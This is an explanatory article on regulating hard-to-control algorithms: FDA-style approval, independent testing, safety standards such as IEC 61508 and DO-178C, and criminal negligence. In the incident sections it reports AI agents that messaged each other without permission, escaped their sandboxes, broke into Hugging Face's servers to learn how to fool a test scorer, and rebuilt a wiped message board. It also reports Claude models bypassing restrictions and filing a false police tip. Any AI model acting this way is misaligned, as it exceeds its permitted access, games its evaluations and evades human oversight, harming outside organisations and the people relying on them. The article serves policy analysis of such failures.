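# Testing, regulation and criminal negligence for algorithms that are hard to control

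## Which algorithms are hard to control, and what counts as mass harm?

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. Some algorithms are hard to control, meaning that the people who make and use them cannot fully predict what the algorithms will do, explain it afterwards or correct it in time. When such a system drives a car, doses a patient or runs code on a company's network, a failure can hurt many people at once. Lawyers and legislators have proposed two responses. One is to require these systems to pass standard tests, run by someone other than their maker, before release and while in use. The other is to prosecute people or companies whose gross carelessness ends in mass harm. Both require lawmakers or courts to define which systems the rules cover and how much harm counts as mass harm.

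### Written and learned algorithms

In most software, a programmer decides in advance what the program should do with each kind of input. If something goes wrong, the programmer can find the error in the instructions and fix it. Tutt gives two examples in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, ranks a web page by how many other pages link to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that many others link to. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked six to eight moves ahead and picked the move that led to the best position. It judged positions by more than 8,000 features of the board, and its programmers had set most of those features and their weights by hand.

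The programmer of a learned algorithm writes a procedure for learning a task and supplies examples, rather than writing rules for the task itself. A spam filter is about the simplest case. Most people could guess that the words "Nigerian Prince" make an email suspicious, but few could say by how much. The filter compares emails that people have marked as spam with emails they haven't, and calculates the weights that best separate the two.

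In more advanced systems, nobody even picks the features. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned to judge positions by playing against itself for 72 hours, and the result compared well with programs that experts had tuned for decades. Giraffe's code contains no explanation of why one position is better than another, so reading it won't show why the program misjudged a position. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from the same kind of process on a vastly larger scale.

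### Predicting, explaining and stopping

Tutt argues that learned algorithms are hard to predict and hard to explain. These are separate problems, and neither is the same as a lack of control, though people often confuse the three. A system is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do, explainable if they can say afterwards why it did it, and controllable if they can correct or stop it before it does harm.

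Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its next move without running the program, because it played better chess than they did. Yet they could trace any move back through the search, and they could switch the machine off. A spam filter may send a message to the junk folder for reasons that no one can reconstruct, but the user can retrieve it, so the lack of an explanation matters little.

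Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did worse on all counts. In the category "U.S. Cities" it answered "Toronto". IBM's engineers had several guesses about the cause: Watson gave little weight to category names, some American towns are also called Toronto, and the Canadian one has an American League baseball team. Tutt writes that they did not really know, and had no ready way to teach Watson not to repeat the mistake. In 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot did not brake for a truck that was turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla offered competing theories, including that the sensors missed the trailer and that the software mistook it for an overhead sign. Tutt thought it unclear whether the algorithm had failed at all.

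Control probably matters most for preventing deaths. A system that nobody can predict or explain may still be safe enough if someone can stop it in time, which might be weeks for a flawed hiring tool but under a second for a car. Where nobody can step in fast enough, safety depends on predicting what the system will do, which is the purpose of testing. Explanation matters more after the event, when a court has to decide whether somebody should have known better.

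Hand-written software can be hard to control too. Tutt notes in passing that any algorithm can become too complex to predict. Often the trouble lies less in a single rule than in what surrounds it. For example, a rule that pushes an aircraft's nose down when the nose is too high is easy to understand, but its effect depends on whether the sensor that measures the angle is working, what other programs do with the same reading, and whether the pilots know the rule exists and can override it before they run out of height. A programmer can understand every line of the code and still not foresee how these factors will combine. Hand-written flight software of roughly this kind contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, and a regulation limited to software that learns would not have covered it.

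### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented recent loss of control did involve learned systems. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in isolated virtual machines (sandboxes) as agents, which can take long series of actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI's postmortem of August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents that should have worked separately left each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, without any human directing them to do so.

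Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, ran their own investigation. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later joined the attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so most of them did not join the attack.

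In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had a general-purpose cheat for the test within four hours. But they had read the academic paper about the test, and their written reasoning shows they worried that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

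OpenAI traced the behaviour to four patterns. One was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Another was persistence on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other two were communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Some agents read the same messages and declined to take part, which suggests that it would have been hard to predict what any one agent would do.

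The company, which called the incident a "warning shot", had also left off many of the safeguards it puts around its public products. In a later experiment, it found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

The agents' behavior could be explained fairly well, since their written reasoning let outsiders reconstruct much of what had happened in six days. But OpenAI failed to control the agents despite several warnings. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged similar activity on June 27, but on-call staff judged that the test need not stop. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. Engineers rebuilt it,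 which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents rebuilt the board within days and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced it publicly.

OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so people could probably have stopped these agents. An argument that OpenAI was careless would start with the lack of monitoring more than with the strangeness of the models.

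### False tips and forms

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest case dated to April. The models were running without their standard safeguards, though Anthropic stressed that none had deliberately tried to escape its test environment. On October 9 the company reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on access to some public data.

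On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a form about unsolved homicides on a Philadelphia police site. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that they did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Whoever wrote the instructions tried to list what could go wrong but missed this case, and a system is unpredictable roughly to the extent that its failures are hard to list in advance.

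The false tip that Claude submitted about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic said most of the behaviour in the October report was a form of persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) also reports that the company was changing its training in response.

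None of these incidents caused mass casualties, and there is no report that anyone was hurt. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts reviewed the AI companies' recent disclosures and found no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. The incidents are good evidence that control can fail, but almost no evidence of how often such a failure would kill people.

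### How much harm is mass harm?

The $1 billion figure comes from the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the harm must also arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of a few listed things. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists them: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomously carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes such as murder or theft; and evading the control of its developer or user.

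Other laws and bills use similar thresholds. New York's RAISE Act at first used 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended version has the same definition as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress also uses 50 people or $1 billion, but counts only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. An earlier draft of California's law set the threshold at 100 people, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly. Legislators needed a number, and there is no deep reason to prefer 50 to 100.

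These definitions leave out many harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, which can affect millions of people without killing any of them. More strangely, the definitions require the deaths to come from a single incident. If a faulty dosing program killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals over a year, the deaths would exceed the threshold and share one cause, but they would be hard to describe as one incident. The definitions also apply only to frontier models, so all of them would exclude the 737 MAX crashes, each of which killed well over 50 people.

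Laws can also fail to cover near misses. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the legal researcher Slabe (2026) cites an analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena found that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

It makes sense, then, to keep the numbers as a rough guide to scale and drop the restrictions. Mass harm is the death or serious injury of many people, or damage on a similar scale, from one failure or a series of failures with the same cause.

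### Who checks, and who answers

A system's developer is the person or company that designs, trains or substantially modifies it. Its deployer is the person or company that puts it to use. OpenAI was both in July 2026, at least if running a model inside the company counts as use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program is normally just a deployer.

A standard is a published, agreed specification of what a product or process must do and how to check that it does. Independent testing is testing by a body that the developer neither owns nor directs. An audit is an outside check of a company's records, methods and claims, and the auditor may never run the system. The METR and Redwood investigation was closer to an audit. The investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its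 safeguards from the investigation.

Civil liability makes a wrongdoer pay for the harm. In a negligence case, the wrong is failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. Criminal liability brings punishment by the state, and criminal negligence generally requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, and American civil law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities. Slabe supports using criminal law, arguing that damages only move money between parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can come with orders to withdraw a model or reform a company.

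Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI, which says the case has no merit. Slabe argues that no existing criminal offence squarely fits, because an AI system is not a legal person, although a human who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes.

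## Why require approval before release?

Under pre-market approval, a company may not release a product until a public authority has accepted evidence of its safety, whereas courts usually take up a product only after it has hurt somebody. American regulators already approve drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors in this way. In 2017 Tutt, then a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed requiring approval for some algorithms, through an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

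### Why courts may act too late

Tutt thinks lawsuits and bad publicity fix problems with most products fast enough. If a toaster catches fire, the owner can see what happened and knows whom to sue, and other buyers hear about it. But a learned algorithm might make a grave error once in ten million uses, or do a little damage to many people over years. By the time anyone noticed a pattern, the product could be in wide use. Buyers can't easily judge the danger, and even after an accident it may be hard to tell whether the algorithm was at fault and which of several companies is responsible.

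Tutt also doubts that courts would learn quickly. Nonspecialist judges would have to adapt old rules one case at a time, and each of the fifty states could end up with its own safety standard. Many harms are easier to prevent during design, by testing more or choosing a more predictable kind of algorithm.

This is mostly an argument about tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue. Tutt says that criminal law will fail too, but spends little time on it separately. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) gives a more specific reason to expect that failure. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describes a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random things on Amazon. If it bought something that was illegal where Kazemi lived, many criminal statutes would not apply to him, because they require intent. Calo worried that robots would produce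 more and more victims with nobody to blame. The example supports his point about crimes that require intent, but it settles little about criminal negligence, which can be proved without it.

### Advisers and accident investigators

Calo himself proposed something much milder than approval, a small commission of engineers and lawyers to advise other agencies, legislatures and courts. It would have no power to enforce anything, because he considered such power highly undesirable so early in the technology's life. He thought the government could not keep borrowing NASA engineers to investigate cars, as it had after Toyota drivers reported cars that accelerated on their own. Some experts had suspected the software, but the US road safety regulator had nobody who could check, so it asked NASA, whose engineers found no electronic cause.

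Calo's examples suggest such advice would have been useful. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011, but defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal the definition. Calo also reports a complaint that the FDA approved surgical robots too quickly by treating them as a variety of keyhole surgery. This means an approval agency can require evidence but ask for the wrong kind.

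*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, expressed doubt that Calo's good intentions would hold up against bureaucratic precedent. This doubt has some basis, since Calo himself wrote that the commission could be the starting point for an agency that later regulated robotics in earnest.

In *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016), the computer scientist Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane, train and boat accidents and publishes the results. Shneiderman's slides for a 2017 lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability*, set out three kinds of oversight: reviewing plans in advance, as a zoning board does; monitoring continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with banks; and analysing failures afterwards.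 The slides leave open how independent the board should be and whether it could demand documents or enforce its recommendations. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), Shneiderman also asked whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers could do part of the job.

Investigators can't protect the first victims of a failure. But it is hard to write a good test for a failure that nobody has seen, so an approval agency would probably need something like Shneiderman's board to tell it what to look for.

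### What Tutt's agency would do

Tutt would leave most algorithms alone. The agency would sort them into types and scrutinise only the most opaque, complex and dangerous.

| Type | Tutt's nickname | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Fully deterministic: a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
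| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself repeatedly, each version building a better one |

Tutt's scale was only a sketch, and it has aged badly. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Many of today's chatbots could probably pass one, but passing would be weak evidence that they are sentient or dangerous. Type 2 includes both film recommenders and surgical robots. The 737 MAX's hand-written flight software would probably count as Type 0, the type Tutt worries about least. Complexity is a poor guide to danger unless the regulator also considers what the algorithm controls. Tutt says the agency should consider potential for harm, but the scale doesn't include it.

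The sample performance standards are more useful. A self-driving car would have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. Tutt based these limits on 2012 figures for American roads. A program that screens job applicants could not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20% among the people it favoured. The developer of a stock-trading program would have to predict, also with 95% confidence, how much its returns would vary, and tell investors.

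All of these standards have the advantage that they can be applied even when nobody can explain how the algorithm works, although proving that the car meets its standard could take an enormous number of miles of driving. Each standard also requires a single task and something to count, and it's not obvious what the equivalent number would be for a chatbot.

The agency would have three levels of power. At the weakest, it would set standards, including design standards for making algorithms easier to explain and guidelines for dividing liability among coders, distributors and users. It could also require disclosure. A light requirement would have an outside organisation certify the code or training data in confidence. A stricter one might have a company describe its product's most likely errors in ordinary language, and a heavy one would make companies publish technical details even if these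 are trade secrets.

For some algorithms, the agency would go further and forbid release without approval. It could attach conditions to its approval, such as limiting a cruise control system to highways, and the law could then punish anyone who marketed the system for city streets. Such conditions might also help prosecutors, since proving that a company broke a written rule is usually easier than proving that it was grossly careless.

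Tutt wants a single federal agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane, and separate regulators could treat it differently. He also expects developers to want federal approval to shield them from state rules and later lawsuits. If it did, victims would lose out whenever the agency made a mistake. Drug companies, however, remain liable for harm after their drugs go on general release, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024).

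### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Tutt chose the FDA because drugs, too, can work for reasons that nobody fully understands. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. Regulators can still approve such drugs on the evidence of trials.

The other half of the argument comes from the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, to make it taste better to children, and sold it without testing its toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress required review before sale. Later, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. The FDA delayed its approval for a year, long enough for the danger to emerge, though the American manufacturer had already handed out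 tens of thousands of doses as "experiments". Congress tightened the rules on drug trials soon afterwards. Tutt would prefer to regulate algorithms before they cause similar disasters.

The comparison works well for some AI. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a defined use, and a trial can measure how many tumours it finds. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

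Approval before release works much worse for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A blood pressure pill has one main use, the same composition in every box, and a benefit that doctors can measure with a cuff. A general-purpose model might draft contracts and also write code for a hospital pump. Its developer can change it after release, other companies can adapt it, and no single measurement captures its benefit.

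In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's drug regulation, argues that an approval system needs a regulator that can veto a product, requires experiments, and uses their results to decide. To do this, the regulator has to know what the product is, who makes it, which experiments the company has run and what the results were. It also needs a list of things that could go wrong and some way to estimate the probability of each.

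Frontier models fit nearly all of these conditions poorly. People can cheaply adapt an approved model, and it is unclear whether the result should count as a new product. Requiring approval for every adaptation would overwhelm the regulator, but exempting them all would let dangerous ones through. A small laboratory might also develop a model without the regulator noticing.

Carpenter uses a formula from insurance to show why the list of harms matters. Let N(t) be the number of harmful events up to time t, and let Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the cost of each. Total harm is then

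X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t).

If events arrive at a steady average rate, and the average harm per event doesn't depend on how many there are, the expected harm over a period is the rate times the length of the period times the average harm per event. For a drug that damages livers, trials give an estimate of the rate, and doctors know from decades of experience what liver damage leads to. There are no past cases of a model taking over a power grid from which to estimate the rate or the average harm. Worse, the harm that occurs may be one that nobody anticipated.

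Carpenter suggests imagining failures systematically, as armed forces do in war games, before trying to estimate their probabilities. He also warns, sensibly, that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

Another way around the problem is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in basing release decisions on safety cases, but also the difficulty of making those decisions when a model's later effects are so uncertain. A safety case suits algorithms better than a drug trial because it doesn't require a single measure of benefit, though the reviewer must be able to spot what the developer left out.

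### Where to put the gate

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and looks at how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices. At each of several approval stages, the developer has to show that the device is safe and effective. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a product stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. If approval isn't required, somebody else has to prove that the product is dangerous, often needing data that the developer holds.

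The institute wants to require approval for general-purpose models before they reach the market, and separate approval for high-risk uses. AI Now thinks the FDA's methods suit particular uses much better than the underlying model, since nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might do harm. It suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the models themselves. AI Now seems right about what a regulator can measure, but there is still a good case for some review of the model, because one flaw in it can spread to thousands of products that use it, and checking each product separately could miss the common cause.

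AI Now also argues that requiring approval would produce evidence about products, and this argument holds even if many of these doubts are justified. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Technology companies can treat fines as a cost of business, but they can't sell a product that the regulator has blocked, so they have a strong reason to produce the evidence it requires. AI Now would have them produce evidence of benefits as well as safety, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits. Even a regulator that made mediocre decisions would create a record that researchers, and later courts, could use.

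However, requiring approval before sale does not cover harm that models do before they are sold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a rule about selling models would not have stopped them. Carpenter observes that a drug that fails its trials mostly sits harmlessly on a shelf. But outsiders may be able to steal an unreleased model and use it.

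Some proposals would therefore require approval earlier, before a model is developed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs. Later, companies might have to submit a risk assessment before each such run, and eventually get approval for it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would also require a safety case before development begins, and argues that such a system would survive a free-speech challenge in American courts. The drawback is that the regulator would have to judge forecasts and the company's precautions, because there would be no model to test yet.

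A regulator also cannot safely approve a product on the promise of later studies. Carpenter cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

### Delay, stale rules, incumbents and expertise

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that delay can kill people. Suppose that road accidents kill 30,000 people a year, that driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving, and that they would halve the deaths on those trips. Each year of delay would then lead to about 1,500 avoidable deaths, and none of the victims would know that a regulator had played a part.

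Regulators can approve a product without requiring it to be perfect. Tutt's standard would require driverless cars only to be as safe as ordinary traffic was in 2012, and conditional approval would let them start on easier roads. The FDA also speeds up some decisions by accepting early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to count deaths. Carpenter thinks successful attempts to trick a model out of its safety rules might serve as a similar early sign for AI, although this only helps if they predict real harm. Releasing a product too soon can also lead to deaths. Calo imagined a driverless car hitting a pram to avoid a shopping trolley. In his scenario, the public outcry ends driverless cars in America, and road deaths rise again.

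So the objection is strong for cars and medical tools with measured benefits, but much weaker for models whose benefits nobody has measured.

Rules can also become outdated. In January 2024, Carpenter gave GPT-4 as an example of a frontier model and expected newer models to surpass it within years or even months. Tutt would give the agency a broad mandate and let it revise the details, rather than have Congress legislate for each product. To people who say it is too early to regulate algorithms, he replies that there may be hardly any time between too early and too late. Carpenter would begin with registration and incident reports, then tighten or loosen the rules based on what regulators learn. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to remove products after sale, and took decades to reach its modern form. This gradual approach seems better for ordinary risks, but it is less reassuring for the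 worst ones because, as Carpenter concedes, a severe enough disaster may be hard to recover from.

Another worry is that approval would protect big companies from competition. AI Now says the FDA's hurdles have done this, and notes that Microsoft lobbied for AI licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter rules and practical support for small companies with few users. That would help with costs, but a small company can adapt a powerful model too, and an exemption based on size would let it skip the review. By Carpenter's analysis, approval is also easier to run when there are only a few firms to watch, which makes the problem worse. Supporters of approval may have to accept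 somewhat less competition.

The last objection is that regulators don't know enough, as the Toyota case showed. The best answer is again Kapczynski's point about drugs, that an agency learns by having the power to demand evidence. It also needs money, and the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks an AI regulator should be funded on the scale of aviation or nuclear power regulators. The FDA's budget was around $8 billion in 2023, about half of it from company fees. AI Now thinks this arrangement gives industry leverage, because the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees. *Certified Safe* favours seriously considering approval for frontier models, but only after governments have put several other measures in place.

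Without enough experts, an agency would end up judging companies by tests the companies had designed themselves. The FDA limits this problem by agreeing with the developer, before a trial starts, on which outcomes will count.

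## How is a standard safety test built?

A safety standard also defines in advance what counts as safe, but for a whole class of products instead of one. Committees of engineers write the standard, and each company then follows the same steps. Suppose a reactor at a chemical plant can overheat. If the pressure rises too far, the reactor bursts and releases toxic gas over the nearby town. The plant's owner wants a shutdown system with a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve that cuts off the feed.

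### From hazard to certificate

The main standard for such systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electronic safety systems in any industry.

A standard safety test starts with a list of hazards. Engineers from the plant and from the system's developer go through the design and ask what happens if a valve sticks or a sensor reads low. The people who run the reactor every day should take part too, since they know things like which valve is usually left half open. Nobody will test for a hazard that isn't on the list, and a hazard that is listed can still be given the wrong severity rating. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's nose-down software as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

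Next, somebody has to decide how often a disaster may happen. The answer can't be never, because no machine is perfectly reliable. Some regulators publish limits, but often the company chooses. Say the owner will accept one burst vessel in 50,000 years, and expects the pressure to become dangerous once every ten years. The shutdown system then has to reduce the risk by a factor of

(1/10) ÷ (1/50,000) = 5,000.

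A safety target may allow a system to fail on one in 5,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate targets for systems that rarely have to act and systems that work continuously.

| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
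| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The reactor needs SIL 3, but this depends on the guess about how often the pressure becomes dangerous. If that happens every year instead of every ten years, the vessel will burst ten times as often as the owner accepted, even if the safety system exactly meets its target.

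Engineers then turn the target into requirements that someone can check, such as "close the valve within two seconds of the pressure passing 12 bar". A program can meet this requirement and still be dangerous if two seconds is too slow.

The developer also has to choose a test method and a pass mark, preferably before seeing any results. For hardware, engineers can use failure records for each part to calculate how often the whole system will fail. Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. Assessors using IEC 61508 therefore judge software largely by how it was made, and the standard calls for stricter methods of design, review and testing at higher levels. Careful methods probably produce fewer bugs, but following the SIL 3 methods doesn't establish that the software meets the SIL 3 failure rate.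 Measuring that rate directly can take more trials than anyone could run.

Somebody then checks the work, a step called conformity assessment. Certification firms such as TÜV Rheinland do this for a fee, although companies can also certify themselves. An outside assessor reads the plans, designs, failure calculations and test results. The developer usually picks and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

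If the assessor is satisfied, they issue a certificate for a particular version and use. Buyers can easily assume it covers more than it does. Sellers advertise "SIL 3 software", for example, but a SIL describes a whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve. A plant that connects a certified computer to a valve that sticks doesn't have SIL 3 protection.

If the developer later edits the program, its engineers have to work out which requirements the change could affect and repeat the tests for those requirements. They have to go back to the assessor for a large change, so they may be tempted to call every change small. The plant's staff should record each failure and tell the developer, who may be the only one able to notice that four plants have had the same fault. These records also show whether the pressure really rises once in ten years. Staff can easily skip this reporting,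 because ignoring a near miss has no immediate consequences.

### Tracing requirements to code

Aircraft software goes through a more elaborate version of these steps. Aviation authorities normally approve it using DO-178C, a document that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The developer first has to work out what would happen if the software failed. Software whose failure could bring down the aircraft is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence". Level D software, whose failure would only inconvenience the passengers, has to meet 26 objectives, two of them with independence.

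Independence here means only that the person checking a piece of work didn't write it. Both people may work for the same company, so this is much weaker than independent testing.

DO-178C also requires written links from each broad requirement to more detailed ones, and from each detailed requirement to particular lines of code and the tests that check them. The links run in both directions, so an inspector can ask which requirement any line of code serves, and a line that nobody can trace to a requirement probably shouldn't be there.

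At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the reactor program closes the valve if the pressure is above 12 bar or the temperature is above 200 degrees. One pair of tests would change only the pressure, and another pair only the temperature.

IEC 61508 and DO-178C both assume that people can write down in detail what a program should do and then find the code that does it.

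### Why a learned program doesn't fit

Now suppose the owner replaces the pressure limit with a learned program. The developer has trained it on years of readings from 200 sensors, and it can recognise a runaway reaction several minutes before the pressure rises. The new program may well be safer, but its developer will struggle to certify it. The broad requirement, that the program detect runaway reactions, is easy to write, but the detailed requirements are hard to write because nobody knew the detailed rules, which is why the developer used a learned program.

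Testing every line doesn't help much either. The code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single test may run nearly all of it. The testing would then be almost complete by the usual measure, but it would reveal very little about the millions of learned numbers that determine the answer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded in a research plan that detailed tracing and repeatable testing are not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies.

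The main difficulty in testing the reactor program is that nobody could say what it would do with readings unlike any in its training. This would be true even if the program, once the developer froze it, gave the same answer to the same readings every time. EUROCAE describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different outputs, but this randomness is a lesser difficulty.

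A program that keeps learning in use is even harder to test. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA warned that learning AI may become less safe than it originally was. The agency still wants to bring AI into aviation under the existing safety requirements.

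Aviation engineers have been working on this since 2019, when SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE created a joint committee. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* lists the gaps the committee first identified in existing standards. The committee then started drafting ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but another EUROCAE schedule from 2025 gave the end of December.

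One substitute is to trace requirements to data instead of code. The developer would list the conditions in which the reactor's program has to work, such as start-up, hot days and every recipe the plant uses, and show that the training and test data include enough of each. An assessor could then check whether a condition, such as hot days, was missing. But the program might still do something strange on an ordinary hot day, and the assessor couldn't look for the cause by reading the code.

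A cheaper solution is to keep the old pressure limit as a backup. If the learned program misses a runaway reaction, the old system still closes the valve, and its SIL 3 certificate is still valid. This is probably the best answer for a reactor, where the safe action is simple and a cheap sensor can detect when it is needed. It works less well for an aircraft, which can't simply stop in flight, or for a chatbot, which has no simple measurement like pressure to show when it is unsafe.

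### Hazards without faults, safety cases and updates

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard derived from IEC 61508, deals with broken parts and software bugs. But a car can also kill someone when nothing is broken. If Tesla's software mistook a trailer for an overhead sign in 2016, as the company suggested, the camera and computer may both have been working as designed.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car can drive, and they use simulations and road tests to look for unknown ones. It's hard to know when to stop looking, because nobody can count undiscovered hazards. The company has to set a target for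 the remaining risk and argue that the car meets it.

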